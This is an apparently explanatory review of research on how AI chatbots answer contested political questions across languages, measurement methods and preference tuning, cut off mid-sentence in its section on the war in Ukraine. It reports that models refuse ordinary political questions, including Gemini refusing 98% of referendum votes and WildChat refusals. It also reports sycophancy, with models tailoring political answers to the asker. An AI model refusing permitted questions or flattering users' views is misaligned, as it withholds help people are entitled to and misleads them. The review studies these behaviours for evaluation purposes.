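# How AI models answer contested social questions across languages and countries, and whether preference tuning shapes the answers

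## What is the claim about preference tuning, and how is a chatbot's answer formed?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and use them to write an answer word by word. People sometimes ask them contested questions, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants, on which informed people disagree because their values or political loyalties differ. Answers can vary with the language of the question and the company that built the model. Critics attribute part of this variation to preference tuning, a stage of training in which people judge which of two answers is better and the model learns to write the kind they preferred. The critics argue that if those people come from a narrow population, the model may present a narrow range of views.

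According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report, the share of people who use chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year. The share is 17% in the youngest age group, but only 1% of people call AI their main source of news. The figures come from an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. In 27 of those markets, the institute also asked about clicking through to the original news source. There, 9% of people used a chatbot for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through, so many users may read only the chatbot's account.

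### Kinds of answer

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses the example question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" A model can take a side, describe several positions and leave the choice to the reader, or give neutral facts about immigration without addressing what to do. It can also refuse to discuss the matter.

Bhatia and colleagues sort such answers by stance, meaning whether an answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on a stated position. The position here is immigration itself, so "yes, stop all immigration" counts as opposing. The researchers examined 500 neutral examples from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that developers use as training material, and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Only the balanced discussions would help someone who wanted to understand the immigration debate.

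Developers also look for subtler faults. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI checks whether a model voices a political opinion as its own, covers only one side where several are legitimate, amplifies the slant of the question, dismisses the user's view, or refuses without good reason. It wrote its test questions in five versions, from charged liberal to charged conservative. Those on the US border range from a complaint about "racist border militarization" to a claim that the country "is being invaded". OpenAI, which used one of its own models to grade the answers, reports that its models rarely refused and that their usual faults were voicing opinions, covering only one side and amplifying the question's slant.

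Some unfairness only appears when two answers are compared. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of even-handedness, which means giving equally good help to matched requests from opposite sides of an issue. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other scores badly. A model can write one-sided essays and still be even-handed if it writes them equally well for both sides. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% on this test, with another Claude model as grader, although only 46% of its answers acknowledged an opposing view.

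### From web text to an answer

Developers first collect a huge number of text examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and adjust the balance of topics and sources, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In pretraining, which takes weeks or months, the model processes this text and learns how its parts relate, becoming a base model. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that a base model tends to reproduce the patterns in its data, including biased and harmful ones. Given the immigration question, it might continue with an editorial, a forum argument or a list of further questions.

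The views that enter at this stage are those of the people who wrote the text, in proportion to how much of their writing remains after filtering. The developer also has some influence, because it chooses the filters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that such choices greatly affect a system's propensities, but the paper addresses dangerous behaviour, and filtering may not change opinions on immigration as much. The mix of languages may also matter. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, put twenty statements about the war in Ukraine to three current models in 112 languages, and the balance of agreement changed with the language. Chupilkin suggests that rival accounts of the war enter through the training text, but did not trace any of them to it.

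Post-training is everything developers then do to turn a base model into a usable assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions. The model can pick up views from whoever wrote the examples, which is often another model. Alpaca, a popular open collection of about 52,000 examples, began with 175 written by people, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produced the rest. The answers in WildChat came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Bhatia and colleagues attribute the many refusals to that source. OpenAI had already tuned both models on human preferences, so the preferences of the people who rated answers for OpenAI can reach an unrelated model through imitation.

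Preference tuning comes next, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne breaks into four steps. First, people whom a company pays or recruits as annotators rank several possible answers. Second, where more than one annotator has judged the same answer, the company combines their verdicts, for instance by majority. Third, it uses the results to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Fourth, it adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the judgements.

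Annotators' views can enter here, but annotators do not always judge freely. When OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, they wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". They had written the labelling instructions and answered questions about hard cases, and Coyne adds that they tended to turn away candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The same procedure can therefore reflect mainly the company's views or mainly the crowd's. In a newer variant, a language model ranks the answers by applying principles that people have written. The rankings then depend on the views of the people who wrote the principles, rather than those of annotators, and on what the ranking model absorbed in its own pretraining.

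Post-training now also includes a lot of training on mathematics and programming, where developers can reward a model for correct results. Contested social questions have no agreed correct answer, so this training affects a model's answers to them indirectly at most.

Developers also write down how a model should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents one such document, the Model Spec, as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and uses in training them, lists political freedom and equal treatment among the values Claude has to weigh. Anthropic also rewards certain character traits in training, including a readiness to discuss different perspectives on subjects such as immigration policy without taking sides. It gives Claude much the same guidance in a system prompt, the instructions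 a model receives before a conversation starts. Anthropic has found that the prompt can make a substantial difference but is not foolproof, and businesses building products on Claude may configure the model to reflect other values.

Governments can pressure developers to change their rules. A US executive order of July 2025 aims to keep "woke" AI systems out of government use, although it was unclear at the time how companies could comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). Instructions added at the end of the process can also change an answer considerably. The political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive some of the most popular models as left-leaning, and that a small change to the prompt led many models to answer more neutrally, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. This makes it hard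 to tell what shaped a finished chatbot's answer. A neutral reply on immigration might come from the annotators, a written rule, or a single line in the system prompt.

### The argument about annotators

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), an early and much-cited study, compared models' answers to US survey questions with those of different groups of Americans, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.810 for people who had not finished high school and 0.784 for postgraduates. The order reversed for text-davinci-003, a later model that had gone through post-training, which scored 0.664 for people without a high-school diploma and 0.703 for postgraduates. Some change between the two models favoured the views of the highly educated. But the comparison covers every step from one model to the other, including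 training on example answers, so it cannot isolate the annotators' influence.

The argument that does single them out is a chain of five claims:

1. Annotators come from particular populations.
2. Their judgements on contested matters differ from other people's.
3. The reward model learns those judgements.
4. Tuning moves the language model towards them.
5. The range of views that the model presents shrinks.

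Researchers can test every link, and the chain can break at any of them.

Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and that Anthropic's were largely white. They share the worry that models will cater to the preferences of a minority. The OpenAI figure fits poorly with the simplest version of the complaint, that Western annotators produce Western models. Annotators drawn heavily from the Philippines and Bangladesh do not represent the world, but it is not obvious why they would pull a model towards the opinions of American postgraduates. OpenAI's instructions and its screening of candidates might explain that pull better than the annotators' own politics.

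Researchers can test whether annotators judge contested answers differently from other people by showing the same answers to several groups. But people often give a rating without holding an opinion, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. So some of what looks like a difference in values between two groups may be noise.

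A reward model can pick up a political preference only if the answers that annotators preferred differ politically from the ones they rejected. Bhatia and colleagues found that in two popular preference datasets, most pairs differ in length, tone or writing style but hardly in stance. Annotators with very unusual views on immigration could therefore pass on almost none of them through such data. A more direct way to check a reward model for political preferences is to have it score matched answers from opposite sides. To measure how tuning changes the language model itself, researchers need to compare that model just before and just after tuning.

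The usual explanation for the shrinking range of answers is averaging. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that combining everyone's preferences into one reward model erases those that conflict. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which 60% of annotators like direct replies and 40% like careful caveats. The tuned model will aim for directness and suit the other 40% badly. This example concerns style rather than politics. Researchers can test whether the same thing happens to opinions on immigration by sampling many answers from a model before and after tuning and comparing their spread.

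### Shift and narrowing

Tuning can shift a model's answers or narrow them, and the two effects are easy to confuse. A shift is a change in the model's average stance, while narrowing is a reduction in the range of positions it gives or describes, regardless of the average. The following example uses invented figures for a model asked how a country should change the number of immigrants it admits. The model is asked five times before tuning and five times after each of two kinds of tuning.

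| Model | Five answers (change in admissions) | Average | Distance from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | −20%, −10%, 0, +10%, +20% | 0 | 40 points |
| Shift without narrowing | 0, +10%, +20%, +30%, +40% | +20% | 40 points |
| Narrowing without shift | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 points |

The model in the second row has moved left, by the standards of most countries' politics, and its answers are as varied as before. The model in the third row has kept its average position but lost all its variety, which a test that measured only the average would not detect.

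Real models can both lean towards educated opinion and bunch their answers on a few options. In the 2023 survey comparison, the match with postgraduates fell from 0.784 to 0.703, and the match with people who had not finished high school fell further. A lean towards educated opinion would explain the difference between the groups. Bunching in the later model's answers would explain the general fall, since every group of Americans contains disagreement, though the fall could have other causes.

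A single answer can also present a range of positions. A model that always answers the immigration question with the same survey of four positions shows no more variety between answers than a model that always refuses, but its readers see four positions instead of none. Both models would count as perfectly neutral on a measure of stance.

The two effects also need different remedies. Recruiting annotators from more countries and classes might correct a shift but would not necessarily prevent narrowing. In the 60/40 example, the annotators could mirror the population exactly and the tuned model would still serve only the majority. Similarly, Coyne says that in practice, even when a pool of annotators is diverse and representative, the reward model built on its judgements may not account for the spread of preferences within it.

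## How is a model's opinion measured, and how far can the measurement be trusted?

To find out whether tuning has shifted or narrowed a model's answers, researchers have to turn the answers into numbers. They can do this in several ways, and the same model can score as left-wing on one test and centrist on another.

### The main instruments

Many researchers give models opinion surveys written for people. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* used 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, had already asked thousands of Americans. Language models assign a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the researchers show the model a question with options labelled A to D and read the probabilities of the four letters, without having it write an answer. A model that puts 70% on D is treated like a population in which 70% of people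 choose D. The researchers leave refusals out of this calculation and compare them separately.

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents agree or disagree, strongly or not, and cannot choose a neutral option. They receive two scores from −10 to +10, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. The scoring rule is proprietary, and the questions may suit Western politics better than other politics, as *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) points out. Researchers keep using the test partly because it allows large, standardized comparisons. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it for that reason and cites evidence that models lean the same way on other questionnaires.

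Voting-advice websites, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and Switzerland's Smartvote, match voters to parties by asking about policy proposals. Researchers can have a model answer the same questions and see which politicians it resembles. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) uses real decisions instead, comparing models' votes with those that parties cast in parliament.

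Other researchers let the model write freely, then have people or a second model label the answer. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on nine models and 24 issues, including Kashmir and the war in Ukraine.

Matched pairs of requests, like those in Anthropic's test of Claude, measure whether a model treats both sides evenly, not which side it takes. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write passages for and against positions on 14 topics, and graded 14.5% of the pairs as asymmetric. These pairs were concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change.

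### Scoring the match with a population

Survey options usually have an order, and the score should reflect it. If everyone in a population strongly agrees with a statement, a model that answers "agree" is closer to them than one that answers "strongly disagree". Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one set of answers into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by two options costs 0.2, for example. With N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1, and the similarity score is:

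similarity = 1 − (Wasserstein distance ÷ (N − 1)), averaged over all questions

The easiest way to find the distance is to keep a running total of each set of answers from left to right, take the gap between the two totals at each option, and add up the gaps. Here is an example with invented figures.

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
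| Model | 5% | 10% | 15% | 70% |
| Population, running total | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Model, running total | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Gap | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0 |

The gaps sum to 1.5. Dividing by 3 gives 0.5, so the similarity is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

A common alternative is Jensen-Shannon similarity, which *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) uses to compare models with the populations of different countries. It compares each distribution with the average of the two and ignores the order of the options. In the population where everyone strongly agrees, the model that always answers "agree" would score 0, the same as the one that always answers "strongly disagree". The Wasserstein version gives them 0.67 and 0. For the figures in the table, Jensen-Shannon similarity is about 0.42 instead of 0.5, so scores from studies that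 use different measures are not comparable. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) uses the underlying formula to measure how much a model's answers disagree with one another.

Neither score distinguishes a shift in the average answer from a narrowing in the spread of answers. With the options numbered 1 to 4, the population in the table has an average of 2.0. A model that always answers "agree" has the same average but no spread, and its Wasserstein similarity is 0.73. A model that splits its answers 15/20/35/30 also scores 0.73, but it has about the same spread as the population and an average of 2.8. To tell the two apart, researchers have to report the average and the spread as well as the score.

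### How much the wording and format matter

These measurements assume that a model would give much the same answer if someone worded the question slightly differently. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, were among the first to test this thoroughly. They found 12 earlier studies that had given models the Political Compass Test, ten of which used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the options. Without that instruction, five of the ten models they tested gave at most one usable answer to the 62 statements. Of the 100 unusable answers they read, 63 presented arguments for both sides and only six were refusals, so forcing a choice replaces many balanced discussions with a single option.

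They then reworded the question in ten ways for two models, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Some rewordings moved a model further across the compass than the distance the test's website put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter throughout, so the direction of their lean varied less than its size.

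The answers changed again when the prompt asked for free text, in the form of a blog post or opinion piece that took a clear stance. Each model reversed its usual answer on about a third of the statements, always from agreement to disagreement. The multiple-choice format may encourage agreement whatever the statement says, a problem known as acquiescence bias. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) pairs multiple-choice questions with free text partly for that reason. But free text may instead encourage disagreement, since the two models tended to disagree with most statements when they wrote freely. These experiments date from January 2024, and the models are long outdated.

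Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar problems in tests of whether a model's values match those of a particular culture. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries' answers was 0.114. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for the text of an option instead of its number, often shifted a model's answers by more than that. A model's answers could easily appear closer to Germans' than to Nigerians' because of how the options were presented. Results on a few cultural dimensions, such as individualism, also predicted results on the others poorly.

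Offering a model a neutral option can change the preferences it appears to have. Earlier research made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues found similar preferences using a four-point scale with no midpoint. When they added a midpoint meaning "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. This does not prove that the forced choices were meaningless, since a model can learn to give the safe reply whenever one is available. But either result alone would give a misleading picture of how the model behaves.

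The answer can also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of 500 Pew questions that divide Americans by party. When the prompt began by saying that a conservative Republican wanted the model's view, the figure dropped to 14–43%. When it named a progressive Democrat instead, the figure rose only to 85–93%.

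Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models infer a particular kind of asker even from a bare survey question. When asked to describe this person, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in nearly all responses. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, they picked the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time. The second result is hard to interpret, because a model might pick the answer it would have given anyway. But the Republican introduction affects the answers whether or not models infer an asker this way, so a left-leaning score from an anonymous questionnaire is a poor guide to what a self-declared conservative will read.

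Comparisons between models may be more reliable than any one model's score. All six models in this experiment leaned left on all three questionnaires when the asker was anonymous. According to Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Sakhawat and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of model explained over 90% of the variance and the phrasing under 2%. But questionnaires that agree could still mislead if they share a weakness, and Barmettler looks for one.

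### Progressive on a questionnaire, centrist in a referendum

Barmettler asked whether a model that leans one way on a questionnaire also leans that way when deciding on actual laws. Switzerland suits this question because its citizens vote on national proposals several times a year and the parties publish voting recommendations.

In the first part of the study, 66 models answered the Smartvote questionnaire in German, and Barmettler compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the larger house of the Swiss parliament. The models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. In the second part, nine leading models read official summaries of 48 proposals put to a national vote between March 2021 and March 2026, and had to answer yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time, so only the other eight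 models were compared with the parties' recommendations.

| | Smartvote questionnaire | Referendums |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between how far right a party is and how much the models agree with it | −0.77 | +0.34 |
| Social Democrats compared with the Centre party | 4 points more agreement | 22 points less agreement |
| Where agreement tends to peak | Left | Centre |

The change in the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). A model's position on the questionnaire also did not predict whether it voted more with the left or the right, although eight models are too few to rule out a weak relationship.

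Barmettler favours the explanation that left-wing parties recommend change more often, and that models are less likely to support a proposal when it is presented with its costs. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on eight, and each model rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. A model that tends to reject change in general will tend to side with the centre and the centre-right on these proposals, whatever political leaning it shows on a questionnaire.

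The contrast between abstract and concrete is less sharp than the title suggests. Smartvote includes some quite specific proposals, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and the two tests cover different proposals. The questionnaire also allowed four answers, while the referendums allowed only two. This difference lowers agreement overall, though Barmettler argues it could not reverse the slope.

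The models may also have remembered the results, since they had probably read about many of these votes in training. GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision on 47 of the 48. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy for votes held after a model's release, but there were few of those. Barmettler also argues that remembering the results would not explain why the models sided with the centre parties, but it might if those parties were usually on the winning side.

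The study shows that a model that scores as left-leaning on a questionnaire may not lean left on other political tasks. The effect of language also varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 47 of the 48 votes, while Mistral Large did so on half.

### What further training does to a test score

Tests of preference tuning need a score that changes when, and only when, a model's politics change. The Political Compass Test is poor at providing one. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trained copies of four small open models on each of eight datasets, four with political content and four without. They also varied the wording of the questions and the settings that control how a model picks its words, collecting 2,693 test results in total.

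Kamal and colleagues found that the settings made little difference to the scores, but the wording and the extra training both changed them. Training on neutral text changed the scores about as often as training on political text. In Llama 3, for instance, neutral data significantly changed the social score in all four tasks, and political data in three. They found much the same with 8 Values, another popular political questionnaire. As they point out, people do not change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, so the test seems to measure something other than political views.

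The models had at most about eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and larger models may be steadier. Still, a change in compass score after preference tuning is weak evidence that the annotators' politics influenced the model. A better experiment would also tune a copy of the same model on preferences with no political content and test whether the copy's score changed as much.

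### Why base models are hard to survey

Surveying a model before and after tuning is difficult because a base model continues a text rather than answering questions. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) found that base models scored near the political centre on average, but their answers were often incoherent or contradictory, and it describes the results as "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive".

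Reading the probabilities of A, B, C and D avoids the incoherent text but doesn't solve the underlying problem. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models, which tended to favour whichever option was labelled A. When the researchers averaged the answers over different orders of the options to cancel this out, the base models' answers were almost evenly spread. This happened even on questions that most people answer the same way, such as whether they had given birth in the past year, so the base models were barely responding to the content of the questions.

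A model that spreads its answers evenly can still get a good similarity score. Against the population in the worked example, a model that puts 25% on each option scores 0.83, while the model that took a position scores 0.5. Such an evenly spread model will also seem to represent whichever groups are most divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this explains much of the apparent match between models and particular groups, both in the census survey and in others. It may also partly explain why, in the 2023 survey comparison, OpenAI's base model davinci matched every education group better than the later, tuned model did.

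The same problem affects claims that tuning narrows the range of views a model expresses. A base model that spreads its answers evenly across the options looks as if it holds many views. If tuning then teaches it to answer based on what the options mean, the spread will fall, and the survey results will show a narrowing even if the base model never expressed a range of views.

Newer base models still answer inconsistently when a question's language or format changes. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) asked more than thirty models questions from the European Values Study, using up to 5,760 versions of each question. The versions differed in language, in the order and labelling of the options, and in whether the prompt ended with a space or a new line. To qualify for further study, a model had to give its most common answer more than 40% of the time, which is twice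 the rate of random guessing. Only seven models qualified, all of them trained to follow instructions. The most consistent, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gave its most common answer 59% of the time.

One way out is to stop asking questions. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measure how well a model predicts texts by different political parties, which works equally well on base and tuned models. Their main measure is perplexity. If a model gives a text of L tokens (words or parts of words) the probability P, then:

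perplexity = 2^(−(log₂ P) ÷ L)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lerner and Yvon tested five base models and their tuned versions, and found that nationalist and radical-right texts were generally harder to predict than social-democratic ones, both before and after tuning.

A text can have low perplexity, meaning that a model predicts it easily, because the model has seen a lot of similar writing or because the text's style is conventional. A model may predict a manifesto well and still argue against it when a user asks for an opinion. Perplexity can show that some political parties' language is less familiar to a model, which matters for tasks such as translation, but it cannot replace a measure of the model's stance.

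### What a sound measurement needs

Researchers should put each question in many wordings, including reversed ones, since a model that agrees with both a statement and its opposite has no clear stance. Alali and colleagues asked every question in three versions, reversed it, added arguments and, for issues tied to particular regions, translated it into local languages. Stances stayed the same throughout in 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue. It makes most sense to speak of a model's position in those cases. For the rest, researchers should report a range of stances. Multiple-choice tests should also vary the order of the options and be run both with and without a neutral option.

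Free-text answers should count most as evidence, because they are what people get from a chatbot. Röttger and colleagues recommend tests that resemble how people will use a model, with conclusions limited to that use. A study of essay writing would then support conclusions about a model's essays, but not about how the same model would advise a voter.

Researchers also need to sample each prompt several times. Röttger and colleagues and Barmettler switched off the randomness in their models' answers, which makes an experiment easier to repeat but hides the variety a user might see. Without it, a model that would support a proposal 55% of the time can look identical to one that would support it every time, so a study of narrowing would miss the variation it needs to measure.

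Finally, people need to check the automated grader. When Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 to label answers as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, it matched human readers on 99% of Mistral's answers and all of GPT-3.5's. In Alali and colleagues' study, the automated judge was right in 58 of the 60 cases that people checked, but the sample was so small that its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 89% to 99%. Both tests involved fairly plain judgements about which side an answer took. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reports that automated judges did not agree reliably on more subjective properties. A grader that can spot support for a policy may therefore be much worse at judging whether an essay treats both sides fairly, so people need to check it separately on that task.

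## Does the same model answer differently in another language?

A model's answers usually change with the language, but researchers disagree about how much. One team found that changing the language of a request mattered about five times as much as changing the model. Another found that models gave almost the same political answers in five languages. Much of the disagreement comes from which questions and languages the researchers chose and how they scored the answers.

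### Survey questions in translation

Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic made an early attempt to measure this in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They built GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, with the answers people in many countries had given. They asked one of Anthropic's chat models these questions in English and compared the probabilities it gave each option with each country's answers.

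The model's answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, they were far more lopsided than people's answers. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

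The researchers thought a question in Russian might bring out more Russian opinions, since Russian speakers wrote most of the Russian text a model learns from. They had the model translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers on the team checked the translations. The model's answers did not move towards those of people who speak these languages. Even in Russian, its answers remained closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians.

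Asked in Turkish whether people should be free to call publicly for violent protests, the model defended free speech, although 57% of respondents in Turkey said the government should be able to prevent such statements. Using Turkish was not enough to elicit the majority's answer, which the model did give when asked in English how someone from Turkey would respond. Naming a country could also lead to caricature. Asked to answer as a Russian would, the model assigned a 73.9% probability to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which only about 31% of Russians had chosen.

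Durmus and colleagues suggest that the model's answers stayed close to Western opinions because most of its training text was in English and most of its human feedback came from North Americans. They did not test the effect of the training text. They did compare different amounts of RLHF and were surprised to find that the amount did not strongly affect whose opinions the answers resembled, which is some evidence against the feedback explanation.

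Newer models seem to respond more to the language of the question. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, in eight languages and compared the answers with those of people in ten countries. They used the World Values Survey's own translations and asked each model to state its answer as percentages across the options, instead of reading the probabilities directly. The table gives the eight models' average similarity to people's answers, measured by the Wasserstein score, on which 1 is a perfect match.

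| Prompt | Match with China | Match with Germany |
|---|---|---|
| In English | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| In the country's language | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| In English, told to answer as someone from the country | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| In the country's language, with the same instruction | 0.859 | 0.877 |

Asking in Chinese brought the answers about as close to Chinese opinion as telling the model, in English, to answer as a Chinese person. Across all models, countries and prompt styles, switching to the country's language improved the match in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. But the improvements were mostly small, and GPT-5 matched German opinion no better in German than in English. The tilt that Durmus and colleagues found has persisted. In English, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for its match with opinion in the United States and 0.786 for Egypt.

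The two studies differ in many ways, so it is hard to say why their results differ. The request for percentages may matter most. When a model has to divide 100% among four options, it may be estimating how a population would answer, and the language of the question is a good clue to which population. Using this clue would make the model better at predicting the results of a survey in Chinese without changing what it tells a Chinese speaker who asks for its view.

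### Where a model puts the middle

Instead of using a survey, Amayuelas and colleagues had models write articles, editorials and reports on political topics. They wanted to know whether a piece that is supposed to be neutral lands in the same place in every language. For each combination of model, language and topic, they located what they call the neutral point in four steps:

1. The model writes ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. For climate change, it might write a news article on mitigation that supports environmental policies, one that opposes them and one that is simply about them.
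2. A separate program turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar content get similar numbers.
3. A simple statistical classifier learns from the embeddings to tell the ten passages in favour from the ten against.
4. The classifier then estimates the probability p that each neutral passage belongs with those in favour.

The score of a neutral passage is:

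score = 2p − 1

A passage that is equally similar to both sides has p = 0.5 and scores 0. One with p = 0.7 scores 0.4, closer to the case in favour. The researchers calculated this score with three embedding programs, put the results on a common scale and averaged them over the ten neutral passages. This gave 2,464 neutral points, one for each combination of 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, based on 73,914 passages.

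This method doesn't require researchers to decide what counts as left or right, because the model supplies both ends of the scale. But those ends can differ between languages. If a model's argument against immigration is fiercer in Thai than in English, the same neutral article will land in a different place on each scale. A difference between languages therefore shows that the model frames the debate inconsistently, but it doesn't show that Thai readers get an article more favourable to immigration.

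The researchers then split the variation in the scores by its source. They call variation systematic if the scores differ by model, language or topic. The rest is variation among the ten neutral passages that the same model wrote on the same topic in the same language.

| Source of variation | Share of systematic variation | Share of all variation |
|---|---|---|
| Language, including how its effect differs by topic | 62% | 7.4% |
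| Topic | 26% | 3.1% |
| Everything involving the model | 12% | 1.4% |
| Passages on the same topic by the same model in the same language | – | 88% |

The claim that language matters about five times as much as the choice of model is based on the figures of 62% and 12%. But those are shares of the systematic variation, which is only 12% of the total. Most of the rest comes from the wording of the request, since the ten neutral passages answered ten different prompts, and switching off the randomness in the models' writing barely changed the result. If someone asks for one article in Greek and one in English, the phrasing of the two requests could easily make a bigger difference than the language.

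No language leaned the same way on every topic. Language alone accounted for 1.0% of all variation, and its combination with topic for 6.4%. Two languages far apart on democracy could be close on another topic, or swap places. Language explained most on democracy (11.4% of the variation within that topic) and gender (11.2%), and least on renewable energy (2.8%). The researchers had expected language to matter more for topics that involve values than for technical ones, but the difference was small and could easily be due to chance. They also tested whether the pattern followed known cultural differences between societies and found no match beyond chance.

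The pattern was similar in all 11 models, which came from nine developers in five countries. The average result of ten models predicted the results of the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The models may have learned similar things from similar text in each language. The translations could also explain the similarity, because every model received the same prompts, which Claude Opus 4.7 had translated from English. A slightly loaded phrase in the Swahili translation, for example, could push all 11 models in the same direction.

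Amayuelas and colleagues tried to estimate how much the choice of translation could affect the results. In each language, the neutral requests used five interchangeable expressions, such as "about" and "concerning". Changing the expression moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. Translation choices could therefore explain part of the language effect, but explaining all of it would take a considerably larger change than swapping one synonym for another. An automated check also flagged 29 of 225 translated words for possibly expressing the wrong attitude, and people had not finished reviewing them. The researchers acknowledge that separating the effect of a language from the effect of these particular phrases would require a second, independent translation.

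Three people also rated neutral passages in English, Spanish, Greek or Russian without seeing the classifier's scores. Their ratings agreed only modestly with the classifier on individual passages (correlations of 0.31 to 0.37) but better on topic averages (0.51 to 0.77). The method is therefore more reliable for broad patterns than for any one article, and nobody has checked it against human readers in the other 12 languages.

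### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

Chupilkin studied a single subject in far more languages, which makes it possible to compare the answers with countries' politics. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored their agreement with ten pairs of statements, each with one pro-Russian and one pro-Ukrainian statement. In one pair, the pro-Russian statement called Western sanctions unjustified and the pro-Ukrainian one called them justified. Each model scored every statement ten times in each language, for a total of 67,200 scores.

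For each language, Chupilkin calculated:

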